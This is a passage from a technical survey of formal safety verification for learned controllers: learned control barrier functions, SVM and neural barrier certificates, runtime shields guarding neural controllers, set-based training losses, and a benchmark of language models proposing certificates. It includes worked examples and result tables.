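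*Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (2022) also uses simulation data to find where a learned controller works. To reduce the amount of data needed, it replaces the SVM with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions come with uncertainty estimates.

### Barrier functions from a robot's sensor

A control barrier function applies the idea of correcting the controller's output to continuous motion. Let the plant be ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and let h be a differentiable function that is at least 0 on the safe set and negative outside it, the opposite sign convention to the barrier certificates in the first section. Then h is a control barrier function if every state x has an input u with

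∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. On the boundary, where h is 0, the condition requires an input that keeps h from falling. Farther inside, h may fall, but more slowly as it approaches 0. At each moment the controller takes the input it would prefer and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for a moving robot.

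For example, a robot with ẋ = u might have to avoid a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with h(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 and α(h) = h. At distance 2 from the centre, the inequality limits the robot's approach speed to 0.75. At distance 1.1 the limit is about 0.1, and at the edge it is 0.

A person can write down the barrier function h for a disc, but a robot in an unknown building has to learn it. *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach* (Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues, 2020) learns h from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Each point where a beam hits an obstacle becomes an unsafe example, and a point a fixed distance nearer the robot on the same beam becomes a safe one. An SVM with a radial kernel separates the two classes. The penalty is infinite for misclassifying an unsafe example but finite for misclassifying a safe one, so noise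 in the data tends to make the robot too cautious. The SVM's score, which is positive on the safe side, serves as h.

Under the safety theorem, a robot that starts outside the learned unsafe region stays outside it, provided that the learned region contains the true one. The hard part is showing this containment. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the learned function h is negative at every sampled unsafe point. They argue that the learned region also covers the obstacles between those points when the sensor's beams are close enough together. Their example of a suitable sensor has beams 0.08 degrees apart. At ten metres, neighbouring beams are about 1.4 centimetres apart, so a thin wire could fit between them.

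A follow-up, *Geometry of Radial Basis Neural Networks for Safety Biased Approximation* (Abuaish, Srinivasan and Vela, 2022), states that the guarantee fails if the sensor is too coarse to capture an obstacle's shape, unless one knows how much the shape can vary between samples. In the paper's simulations, the learned boundary also cut into obstacles on sides the sensor had not yet seen.

The theorem also requires h to satisfy the control barrier condition, which training does not enforce. The simulated robot in the 2020 study could move in any direction at any speed (ẋ = u), so some input satisfies the inequality wherever the gradient of h is nonzero. The state of a vehicle with momentum also includes velocity, but LiDAR points show only positions, so an SVM trained on them would learn something like "distance p at least 0". With this h, no input satisfies the inequality if the vehicle is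 approaching the wall too fast, as with the braking vehicle in the first section. In the published version of their paper, Srinivasan and colleagues leave it to future work to learn functions that respect the barrier condition and to study the effect of computing delays.

Abuaish and colleagues examine another weakness of radial kernels. Far from all the training data, every kernel term is close to 0, so h is almost constant, its gradient is almost 0, and the input hardly affects the left-hand side of the inequality. They show that this does not happen near the learned boundary, and consider it a minor problem for navigation.

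Srinivasan and colleagues tested two versions. The offline version, which the theorem covers, collects data from the whole area before the robot sets out. The online version retrains h as the robot moves, so each new h can have a different safe set, and they claim only local safety for it. On a course with five elliptical obstacles, they compared the robot's paths from ten starts with the paths it would take if it knew the obstacles exactly. The average correlation was 0.98 offline and 0.92 online. The average Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths get, was about 0.06 offline and 0.09 online in a workspace of 3.2 by 2 units. The learned functions steered the robot much as the true ones would have, but these results provide little evidence about gaps between beams or robots with momentum.

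### Why sums of exponentials are hard to check

With a complete model of the plant, one could try to check these SVMs for all states, as NIL did with its polynomials. The radial kernel makes this harder. Its decision function is

h(x) = b + Σ cᵢ·exp(−ν‖x − xᵢ‖²),

with one term for each support vector xᵢ. The terms of a polynomial kernel combine into a single polynomial of limited size, but exponentials with different centres do not combine in this way. The water-treatment SVM had about 1.2 million training pairs, and every training pair that an SVM misclassifies is a support vector. If it made as many errors in training as in testing, its formula has more than 100,000 terms in ten variables. The robot's barrier function is more complicated still, because it passes the position through one layer of radial kernels before the SVM applies another, so it contains exponentials of exponentials.

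NIL's exact check uses quantifier elimination, which works only for polynomials. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that an exact decision procedure exists for formulas with exponentials if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, but such a procedure would not necessarily be practical.

The alternative is to compute guaranteed bounds on h over small boxes that together cover the region of interest. Bounding one exponential over a box is easy, since it is largest at the point nearest its centre and smallest at the farthest point. But adding the bounds loses precision, because the terms do not all reach their extremes at the same place. For example, exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 0.1)²) ranges from −0.07 to 0.01 for x between 0 and 0.5, but bounding the two terms separately gives −0.22 to 0.15. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but halving every side of a ten-dimensional box produces 1,024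 boxes, and a checker may have to repeat the halving many times.

Karg and Lucia's four-dimensional loops would be an easier target, especially with the ellipsoids, which are quadratic. Karg and Lucia tested both kinds of set only by simulation. In the same year, *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) also started from simulations of a neural loop, but used them to find a barrier certificate that an SMT solver could verify.

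## The first safety proofs for loops with a neural controller, 2018 and 2019

When a neural network controls the plant, consecution is the only one of the three conditions on an inductive invariant that changes, because every step of the system now passes through the network. Initiation and sufficiency stay the same because they compare the candidate with the initial and unsafe sets, which do not depend on the controller.

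A loop with one state variable shows the difference:

```
plant:       x′ = x + u
controller:  u = ReLU(1.2 − 0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x − 1.2)
```

The system starts with x anywhere from 0 to 1, and x ≥ 3 is unsafe. At most one of the two ReLU units is active at a time, and together they output 1.2 − 0.5x. The closed loop is therefore x′ = 0.5x + 1.2, and each step halves the distance from x to 2.4.

On a line, a classifier chooses a threshold t, which gives the candidate invariant x ≤ t. The threshold with the widest margin between the starting state 1 and the unsafe state 3 is 2. The candidate x ≤ 2 fails because the loop moves the state 2 to 2.2, which is above the threshold. Simulating the loop from 1 gives the states 1.7 and 2.05, which the learner can add as good samples one at a time.

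| Highest good sample | Threshold | Next state from the threshold | Consecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | fails |
| 1.7 | 2.35 | 2.375 | fails |
| 2.05 | 2.525 | 2.4625 | holds |

Testing the threshold itself is enough because a larger x always leads to a larger x′. The candidate satisfies consecution if 0.5t + 1.2 ≤ t, which means t ≥ 2.4. Every threshold from 2.4 up to, but not including, 3 therefore works.

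This shortcut relies on knowing that the network computes a straight line. Suppose the network has three more units, which add

100·ReLU(x − 2.10) − 200·ReLU(x − 2.11) + 100·ReLU(x − 2.12)

to its output. The sum is zero except between 2.10 and 2.12, where it forms a spike of height 1. The run from 1 jumps from 2.05 to 2.225 and misses the spike, so the learner sees the same samples and again proposes 2.525. But a run from 0.08 goes through 1.24 and 1.82 to 2.11, and the next step takes it to 3.255, which is unsafe. About 4% of the starting states lead to the unsafe set in this way. To rule out such cases, a checker has to account for the network's output at every state in the candidate.

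An SMT solver can treat each ReLU unit as two cases, active and inactive, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) tried to put the network and the plant into a single formula, but the check timed out after an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. Generic solvers scale poorly with network size, and specialised network verifiers cannot handle the plant's part of the formula.

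Two early methods dealt with this problem differently. The 2018 method kept the whole network in the formula but was applied to a plant with only two state variables. The 2019 method proved an invariant for a much simpler controller and used that invariant to guard the network while the system ran.

### Fitting a function to simulations

In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues looked for a barrier certificate of the form B(x) = W(x) − ℓ. The function W is positive and decreases along the system's runs, and the level ℓ is a positive number. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so B decreases wherever W does, whatever the level. This allows the method to find W first and choose ℓ afterwards:

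1. Simulate the closed loop from random starting states.
2. Write W as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Use a linear program to find coefficients for which W is positive and decreasing along the simulated runs.
3. Ask dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as sine and tanh, for a state between the initial and unsafe sets where W does not decrease fast enough (the required rate is 10⁻⁶). If dReal finds one, simulate from that state, add the new constraints and return to step 2.
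4. Search for a level ℓ such that the set W ≤ ℓ contains every initial state and no unsafe state. Halve the range of possible levels after each failure, and have dReal check both conditions.

The procedure stops without a conclusion if the linear program has no solution or either search reaches its maximum number of attempts. If step 4 succeeds, the system is safe for all time.

Step 3 requires W to decrease throughout the region between the initial and unsafe sets, whereas a barrier certificate has to decrease only on its own boundary. Because of this stricter condition, any level of W in that region gives a valid certificate, but the method cannot prove some safe systems safe. For example, the continuous counterpart of the loop above, ẋ = 1.2 − 0.5x, comes to rest at 2.4, which is outside the initial set. The state does not change there, so no W can satisfy step 3, even though any threshold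 between 2.4 and 3 gives a valid barrier certificate. The method therefore suits systems that settle inside their initial set, such as a vehicle that starts near a path and is supposed to stay on it.

### How the linear program differs from an SVM

Like an SVM with a polynomial kernel, the linear program fits a curved function by solving a problem that is linear in the coefficients. Let W be ax² + bxy + cy², and suppose a simulated run goes from (1,2) to (0.5,1.5). W decreases between these two states if

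a + 2b + 4c > 0.25a + 0.75b + 2.25c,

which simplifies to 0.75a + 1.25b + 1.75c > 0. Each piece of simulation gives a linear inequality of this kind, just as each training sample does for an SVM.

The constraints come from different information, however. The linear program fits W to data about how the system moves, without labels and without using the initial and unsafe sets. Implication counterexamples also describe how the system moves, but requiring W to decrease everywhere leaves no labels to choose, so the problem stays convex. An SVM also looks for the widest margin, whereas the linear program only has to satisfy its constraints.

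An earlier simulation-based method, from Ratschan's *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017), is closer to an SVM. It fits a function V that must be negative at sampled initial states and positive at sampled unsafe ones. A simulated run from s to s′ adds the condition "V(s) > 0 or V(s′) < 0", which is an implication. In the one-dimensional loop, the step from 2 to 2.2 would rule out all thresholds from 2 to 2.2.

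Ratschan's method looks for the most central function that satisfies all these conditions, meaning the one whose coefficients lie farthest from violating any of them. This resembles an SVM's widest margin. Choosing a central candidate is also useful because refuting it tends to eliminate many others. The "or" makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so the method accepts solutions that are not quite optimal. In Ratschan's experiments, the resulting certificates were always correct, and checking them rigorously took negligible time.

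### A car with up to 1,000 neurons

Tuncali and colleagues tested their method on a model of a car that drives at constant speed V and has to follow a straight line. The state consists of the distance d from the line and the angle θ between the car's heading and the line. The equations simplify to

ḋ = V sin θ and θ̇ = −N(d, θ),

where the network N does the steering. It has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, equivalent to tanh. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the weights and keeps those that work best, trained it on a path with bends. In the safety problem, the car starts at most 1 unit from the line and at most 11.25 degrees off course. It must stay within 5 units and just under 90 degrees. W was quadratic, so the certified region was an ellipse.

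The method proved the car safe with networks of 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons. The table gives averages over 30 runs for six of the twelve network sizes.

| Hidden neurons | Rounds to find W | Seconds per dReal query in step 3 | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

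The linear program that proposed candidates never took more than about two seconds on average. In the slow cases, most of the time went into checking the candidates. With 700 or 1,000 neurons, the first candidate always passed.

The table is weak evidence for Tuncali and colleagues' conclusion that the approach scales well. They attributed the slow cases at 300 and 500 neurons to dReal's search heuristics. But the 30 runs differed only in their initial simulations, and each row appears to use a single trained network, so the slow rows may reflect the particular functions that those two networks had learned. The table does show that a proof is possible with 1,000 neurons. One reason is that dReal searches over only two state variables, however large the network is. More state variables would enlarge the search space, and the study did not test this. Tuncali and colleagues also warned that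 they had not applied the method to real designs.

The simulations ran in MATLAB, which may compute tanh slightly differently from dReal. This difference cannot invalidate the proof, because the simulations only suggest candidates. But the proof applies to the network as dReal represents it, so Tuncali and colleagues had to assume that the deployed controller uses the same weights and functions.

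### A simple program that imitates the network

Many researchers doubted that direct proofs would ever be enough for complete autonomous systems. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) called it unrealistic to expect anyone to verify every part of such a system, and saw more promise in monitoring systems and correcting them as they run.

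In the Simplex architecture, an existing design of this kind, an unverified controller runs the plant until a safety violation is imminent, and then a simpler controller that has been proved safe takes over. Yang, Islam and colleagues showed how to use barrier certificates to decide when to switch. The design requires someone to supply a suitable backup controller.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, derived the backup from the network. Their method searched for a short program that acts much like the network, and proved an invariant for the program. It did not use a classifier, although three of them had built the 2018 solver that combined SVMs with decision trees.

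In their experiments, the program was a weighted sum of the state variables, at least to begin with. The search starts with all weights at zero. It shifts them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, simulates both versions, and moves the weights towards the version that better matches the network's actions. Entering an unsafe state carries a large penalty. For an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the result was

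u = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

This program replaces the network in the consecution condition. If the plant's equations are polynomial, so is the condition, and sum-of-squares optimisation can search for a polynomial barrier certificate E whose value never increases from one step to the next. The invariant is the set of states where E ≤ 0.

A single weighted sum may not be safe from every starting state. If the proof fails, the method picks a starting state, halves the size of the region around it, and tries again with only the initial states in that region. Once it has a weighted sum and an invariant for one region, it picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and repeats the process. The final program uses the weighted sum whose invariant contains the current state. Each weighted sum keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the union of the invariants is also an invariant. For a pendulum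 that must stay within 23 degrees of upright, the method needed three weighted sums. The method may never finish, because the regions can keep shrinking.

### The program as a guard

The proof for the program does not carry over to the network, which may act differently in some states. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the two together. At each step, a guard (they call it a shield) does the following:

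1. Compute the network's action and predict the next state.
2. If that state lies in the invariant, carry out the network's action.
3. If not, carry out the program's action instead.

Safety follows by induction. If the current state is in the invariant, the next one is too, either because the guard has tested the next state or because the program's action always keeps the state in the invariant. In the one-dimensional loop with the spike, the program could be u = 1.2 − 0.5x, with the invariant x ≤ 2.525. At x = 2.11, the network's action would lead to 3.255, which is outside the invariant, so the guard uses the program's action and the state moves to 2.255.

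The guard tests whether the next state is in the invariant, which is stricter than testing whether it is safe. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that blocking only the actions that lead directly to an unsafe state can come too late, as with the braking vehicle in the first section. An invariant of the program cannot contain states from which a crash is unavoidable, so the guard acts while a safe action still exists.

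Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 control problems with 2 to 18 state variables. The networks had two or three hidden layers with 200 to 500 neurons each. Synthesis took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. They simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each problem. On seven of the simpler problems, the unguarded network never failed and the guard never intervened. The table shows the results for the other eight.

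| Problem | State variables | Failures without the guard | Interventions | Share of all steps | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 0.004% | 6.41% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 0.001% | 9.65% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 0.036% | 5.62% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 0.005% | 4.66% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 0.001% | 8.65% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.0002% | 3.17% |
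| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 0.022% | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 1.87% | 21.31% |

The guard prevented all of these failures, and most of its interventions seem to have been necessary. In the platoon of eight cars, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so preventing one failure could take many interventions. On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The rest were unnecessary, because the penalty for unsafe states had made the program more conservative than necessary.

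The guarded network performed better than the program alone on all 15 problems, which is a reason to keep the network even though the program is safe by itself. The pole on a cart took 681 steps on average to settle with the guarded network and 1,913 with the program alone. For the self-driving car, the figures were 146 and 514.

### Choosing the invariant

A larger invariant gives the network more freedom, and polynomials of higher degree can describe larger invariants. In a separate experiment, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced the interventions on the pendulum from 40,542 to 30,787. (The main experiment also used degree 4 but had only 65 interventions, so the two must have used different settings.) For the self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4%, and the added running time rose from 7% to 27% because the guard evaluates the polynomial at every step.

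The search can also fail because the degree is too low or too high. With degree 2, the method found no invariant for the pendulum or the self-driving car within two hours. For the platoon of eight cars, degree 2 was enough, but the search with degree 8 exceeded the time limit. A polynomial of degree 8 in 16 variables has up to 735,471 coefficients. Removing the network from the proof made it possible to verify larger plants, but the number of state variables still limits the method.

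### What the proof covers

The 2019 proof covers the network, program and guard together. It would hold even for a network with random weights, because the guard would override the network whenever necessary. The proof is therefore no evidence that the network is safe without the guard, and eight of the 15 networks were not. The other seven each ran for five million simulated steps without a failure, which does not prove that they are safe. The 2018 proof applies to the network itself, so the car does not need a guard.

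The two approaches can be combined by checking before deployment whether the guard would ever intervene. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a verifier to look for a state in the invariant where the network's action would fail the guard's test. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the network is safe without the guard. In the one-dimensional loop with the invariant x ≤ 2.525, the original network passes this check, and the one with the spike fails it at 2.11.

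Both proofs also depend on the model of the plant. Zhu and colleagues replaced non-polynomial terms such as sines with polynomial approximations, and continuous motion with steps of 0.01 seconds that each use the rate of change at the start of the step. They note that this can be inaccurate for strongly non-linear systems. The guard uses the same model to predict the next state, so an error in the model could affect both the proof and the guard's decisions. The method can allow for bounded disturbances, but it estimates the bounds from data, so the proof would not cover a disturbance larger than any observed so far. Tuncali and colleagues kept the sine and the continuous motion, but assumed that the controller reacts continuously, which a digital controller does not.

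### When the surroundings change

A new guard can adapt a trained network to new conditions without retraining it. Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier after training, and the network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Synthesising a new program and invariant for the guard took 581 seconds, while training a new network would have taken at least 1,500. The new guard intervened 8,748 times and prevented all the failures. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving problem, the guard had to intervene 108,320 times, in about 2% of all steps.

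If such an obstacle is permanent, the guard will keep intervening around it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the certificate once. The method keeps the original certificate and controller except in a box around the obstacle, where it fits a new certificate and changes the controller only if necessary. It also checks that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can enter or leave the box. The repair succeeded in all tests on four control problems with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

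## Neural networks as the separating function, from 2020

The barrier certificates of 2018 and 2019 were polynomials, even when the controller was a neural network. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues instead used a neural network as the barrier function B in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (2020). Like an SVM, a neural barrier certificate has a negative output on one side of a boundary and a positive output on the other. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so users don't have to choose a kernel or a polynomial degree in advance.

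### One penalty for each barrier condition

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the samples. A typical loss for barrier certificates comes from Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*. It is a weighted sum of three penalties:

- max(0, B(x) + ε₁) for each sampled initial state;
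- max(0, −B(x) + ε₂) for each sampled unsafe state;
- max(0, ∇B(x)·f(x) + ε₃) for each sampled state near the boundary.

"Near" means that |B(x)| is at most a small number ε₄, because a sample almost never lies exactly where B is zero. The tolerances ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ make each condition slightly stricter than necessary, to cover the states between the samples.

An SVM that tolerates some errors minimises

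½‖w‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − lᵢ(w·xᵢ + d)).

With B = −(w·x + d) and tolerances of 1, the terms in this sum equal the penalties for initial and unsafe states. The SVM also has the term ½‖w‖², which widens the margin, but its objective does not depend on the motion f. Srinivasan and colleagues used unequal penalties for safe and unsafe points, which do not add any dependence on f.

The braking vehicle from the first section shows that B can increase on a boundary that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. Let p be the vehicle's distance from the wall and v its velocity, with ṗ = v and v̇ = 1. The vehicle starts with p from 2 to 3 and v from −1 to 1, and p ≤ 0 is unsafe. The widest-margin boundary is p = 1, so B = 1 − p. The penalties for initial and unsafe states are zero. But B changes at the rate −v, which is 1 at the boundary point p = 1, v = −1, so the third penalty there is 1 +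 ε₃.

A network with one hidden neuron can satisfy all three conditions:

B = ReLU(0.1 − v)² + 0.5 − p.

This function is at most −0.29 on the initial set and at least 0.5 on the unsafe set, and it decreases at a rate of at least 0.1 everywhere. Its boundary lies farther from the wall when the vehicle approaches faster.

### Training with counterexamples

The first neural method sampled the state space densely, trained the network and then checked it. If the check failed, training started again on the same data. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, put the checker inside the loop:

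1. Train the network on 500 or 1,000 random states.
2. Ask an SMT solver for an initial state where B is positive or an unsafe state where it is not.
3. If there is none, ask for a state where B is zero and increasing. If the solver runs out of time, search the wider region |B| < 0.05 instead.
4. Scatter random points around any counterexample, move them in the direction that makes the violation worse, add them to the samples and train again.

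Step 3 takes the most computation, so the solver skips it while easier counterexamples remain. The wider search may return a state that violates nothing, but this only adds a training sample. The loop ends when the solver proves that there are no violations, which is not guaranteed to happen.

Peruffo and colleagues also found that training could reduce the third penalty, which counts only samples near the boundary, by placing the boundary where there were no samples. Widening the region that counted as near did not prevent this. They replaced the penalty with a capped reward for having B decrease at samples near the boundary. They also gave small rewards for initial and unsafe samples, because without them training stopped as soon as the values were barely right, and the checker easily refuted the result.

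They tested the loop on eight systems, none with a neural controller. The table gives training time plus checking time in seconds. SOSTOOLS, a sum-of-squares program, also produced polynomials of degree up to 4, and the last column shows the results of checking them with Z3 under a 60-second limit.

| System | Variables | Counterexample loop | Earlier neural method | Sum-of-squares polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
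| Darboux | 2 | 27.2 + 0.04 | 54.9 + 20.8 | none found |
| Exponential | 2 | 13.9 + 0.01 | 234.0 + 11.3 | none found |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 19.6 + 0.01 | 3,165.3 + 1,003.3 | none found |
| Polynomial | 2 | 64.3 + 0.02 | 1,731.0 + 635.3 | refuted |
| Hybrid | 2 | 9.0 + 15.5 | not applicable | proved |
| Linear | 4 | 76.8 + 0.2 | not tested | check timed out |
| Linear | 6 | 74.9 + 1.3 | not tested | check timed out |
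| Linear | 8 | 95.8 + 74.6 | not tested | check timed out |

The loop needed at most eight rounds. On obstacle avoidance, it started from 500 samples, while the earlier method used about 2.1 million. The checking times for the earlier method come from its original paper and were measured on a more powerful computer, so the comparison, if anything, understates the difference.

SOSTOOLS took only 8 to 26 seconds to produce a candidate, but Z3 confirmed just one of the five. Peruffo and colleagues attribute this to the candidates' coefficients, which differ greatly in size and have many decimal digits. SMT solvers handle such coefficients badly.

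Their own check has a theoretical gap. It accepts a B that does not increase where B = 0, and the first section's counterexample shows that this condition is not always enough. The gap does not affect the linear systems, because their certificates have flat boundaries, where the gradient of B is never zero.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao and colleagues trained a controller N together with B. The third penalty then contains f(x, N(x)), so training can remove a violation by changing either the boundary or the controller's actions.

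The controller network had one hidden layer of five ReLU neurons, and the certificate network had one hidden layer of ten neurons. Its neurons used a smoothed ReLU, ½x + √(¼x² + 0.0001), because the certificate, B, must be differentiable everywhere. The training data were points on a grid, about 65,000 for a problem with two variables, and generating them required no simulation.

Training stopped when the loss was zero on every sample, and the SMT solver iSAT3 then checked all three conditions. If the check failed, Zhao and colleagues raised the tolerances and trained further, without using counterexamples. For the car that Tuncali and colleagues had verified in 2018, the first pair of networks failed the check with ε₃ = 0, and the next pair passed with ε₃ = 0.01.

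Raising ε₃ does not always help. If the plant moves fast, ∇B·f can be very negative even though the motion is almost parallel to the boundary. A small error in the gradient's direction then changes the sign of ∇B·f, and iSAT3 used an approximate gradient. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a penalty that divides ∇B·f by the lengths of ∇B and f, so it depends only on the angle between them.

| System | Variables | Training, average of five runs (s) | Checking (s) |
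|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a line | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Academic example | 3 | 891 | 6,071 |

With three variables, checking took 22 minutes or more, compared with seconds for two, although the networks had the same hidden layers. The bicycle result needs some caution because the 2020 problem allowed the handlebar to turn by up to 2.2 radians, while the model divides by the square of the angle's cosine, which is zero at about 1.57. In the journal version, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) lowered the limit to about 1.26 but reported the same times, so those times may be for the older problem.

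A safe controller can still perform poorly. The first verified car stayed within 5 units of the line, as required, but settled far from it. Zhao and colleagues added penalties for coming to rest anywhere except the target, and the car then returned to the line in simulation. The solver proved only safety, so the return to the line is not guaranteed.

Later tools combined joint training with counterexamples. *Fossil 2.0* (2023) learns neural controllers together with several kinds of certificate. It is a new version of a program that grew out of work by Peruffo and colleagues.

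### A loss computed over sets of states

In all these methods, a loss of zero means only that the network is right on its samples. In May 2026, Kranzlmüller and colleagues replaced the samples with sets, so that a loss of zero is itself a proof. Their loss has three parts, where ε is a small positive number:

- max(0, ε − b), where b is a guaranteed lower bound on B over the unsafe set;
- max(0, c), where c is a guaranteed upper bound on B over the initial set;
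- max(0, ε + r) for each piece of the boundary, where r is a guaranteed upper bound on ∇B·f over that piece.

If the loss is zero, then b is positive, c is at most zero and every r is negative, so B meets the three barrier conditions. B may still meet them when the loss is positive, because the bounds may be loose.

The method computes the bounds by passing whole sets through the network. Each set is a zonotope, which contains every point that can be reached from a centre by adding fixed directions, each scaled by a number from −1 to 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another, so this step is exact. At a non-linear layer, the method computes a zonotope large enough to contain every possible output. It bounds the gradient in the same way, working backwards from the output.

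The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the method locates it again at each training step. It cuts the state space into pieces, discards those where the bounds show that B cannot be zero, and shrinks the remaining pieces around the boundary. It can repeat this process for a tighter fit.

The one-neuron certificate for the braking vehicle shows why dividing the range of v into small pieces helps. Its rate of change is −2·ReLU(0.1 − v) − v, which is never above −0.1. But for v from −1 to 1, simple interval bounds give upper bounds of 0 on the first term and 1 on the second, so the upper bound on their sum is 1 and the loss is positive. With pieces 0.05 wide, the upper bound on each piece is −0.05 or lower, and the loss can reach zero. Zonotopes usually need fewer pieces because they represent how the terms depend on each other.

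Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 benchmarks with two to nine variables, none with a neural controller. They compared it with Fossil, PRoTECT and SynNBC, which is from *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* by Zhao, Qi and colleagues. Fossil and SynNBC alternate between training a network and checking it, while PRoTECT searches for polynomial certificates using sums of squares. The table gives the average time in seconds over ten runs, with the success rate where a tool solved a problem in only some runs.

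| Benchmark | Variables | Boundary in set-based method | Set-based | Fossil | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | flat | 0.5 | 0.1 | failed | 0.2 |
| Two Barriers | 2 | curved | 0.6 | 2.8 | failed | failed |
| Peruffo | 4 | flat | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo | 6 | flat | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | flat | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Darboux | 2 | curved | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | failed | failed |
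| Polynomial | 2 | curved | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | curved | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | curved | 19.0 | 0.1 | failed | failed |
| Ratschan (four versions) | 3, 5, 7, 9 | flat | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.6 | failed | failed |

The set-based method solved every benchmark in all ten runs. Fossil was faster on four of the 13, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. Of the nine problems on which the set-based method was faster, seven needed only a flat boundary. On the five problems with curved boundaries, the set-based method was faster on two and slower on three. On Exponential, it took 19 seconds and Fossil took 0.1.

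The perfect success rate also depends on settings that Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose separately for each benchmark. In further tests on the four-variable Peruffo system, a single linear layer always succeeded, while deeper networks succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on how finely the method divided the state space. On Exponential, the single layer never succeeded, and the deepest network succeeded in at most 90% of runs. So a user still has to choose the type of boundary, much as an SVM user has to choose a kernel.

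### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose a barrier certificate as a formula, as it can for program loops. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, November 2025) provides 100 test problems with one to eight variables, including linear and non-linear systems in discrete and continuous time. In 68 of them, the model must also supply a controller, which it writes as a formula.

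Taheri and colleagues compared a single prompt with a procedure that gives the model a solved example of a similar problem, if one exists, and then reports the model's errors to it. A proposal must first pass a test on 5,000 sampled states, of which 30% are initial states, 30% are unsafe states and the rest come from the whole state space. SMT solvers then check the proposals that pass. The model gets up to five main attempts, each with up to four revisions.

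| Model | Single prompt | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the feedback. With a solved example, where one was available, Claude solved 49 problems on the first try, only eight more than with the single prompt. Revisions and new attempts added 41. The ten problems it did not solve involve complicated mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms, and the solvers also timed out on some of them.

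Taheri and colleagues conclude that state-of-the-art models cannot design valid certificates on their own. That was a strong conclusion to draw from these two models even in 2025, and both are far behind the best models of late 2026.

Some of the problems are also easy. One discrete-time system shrinks its state by a factor of 100 at every step, and the model's certificate is a circle. Another system has four variables, each with its own control input, so a controller can push each variable directly towards zero. The procedure sometimes replaces functions such as sine with Taylor approximations before the formal check. A proof about the approximation applies to the original system only if the checker accounts for the approximation error.

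### Networks compared with SVMs and polynomials

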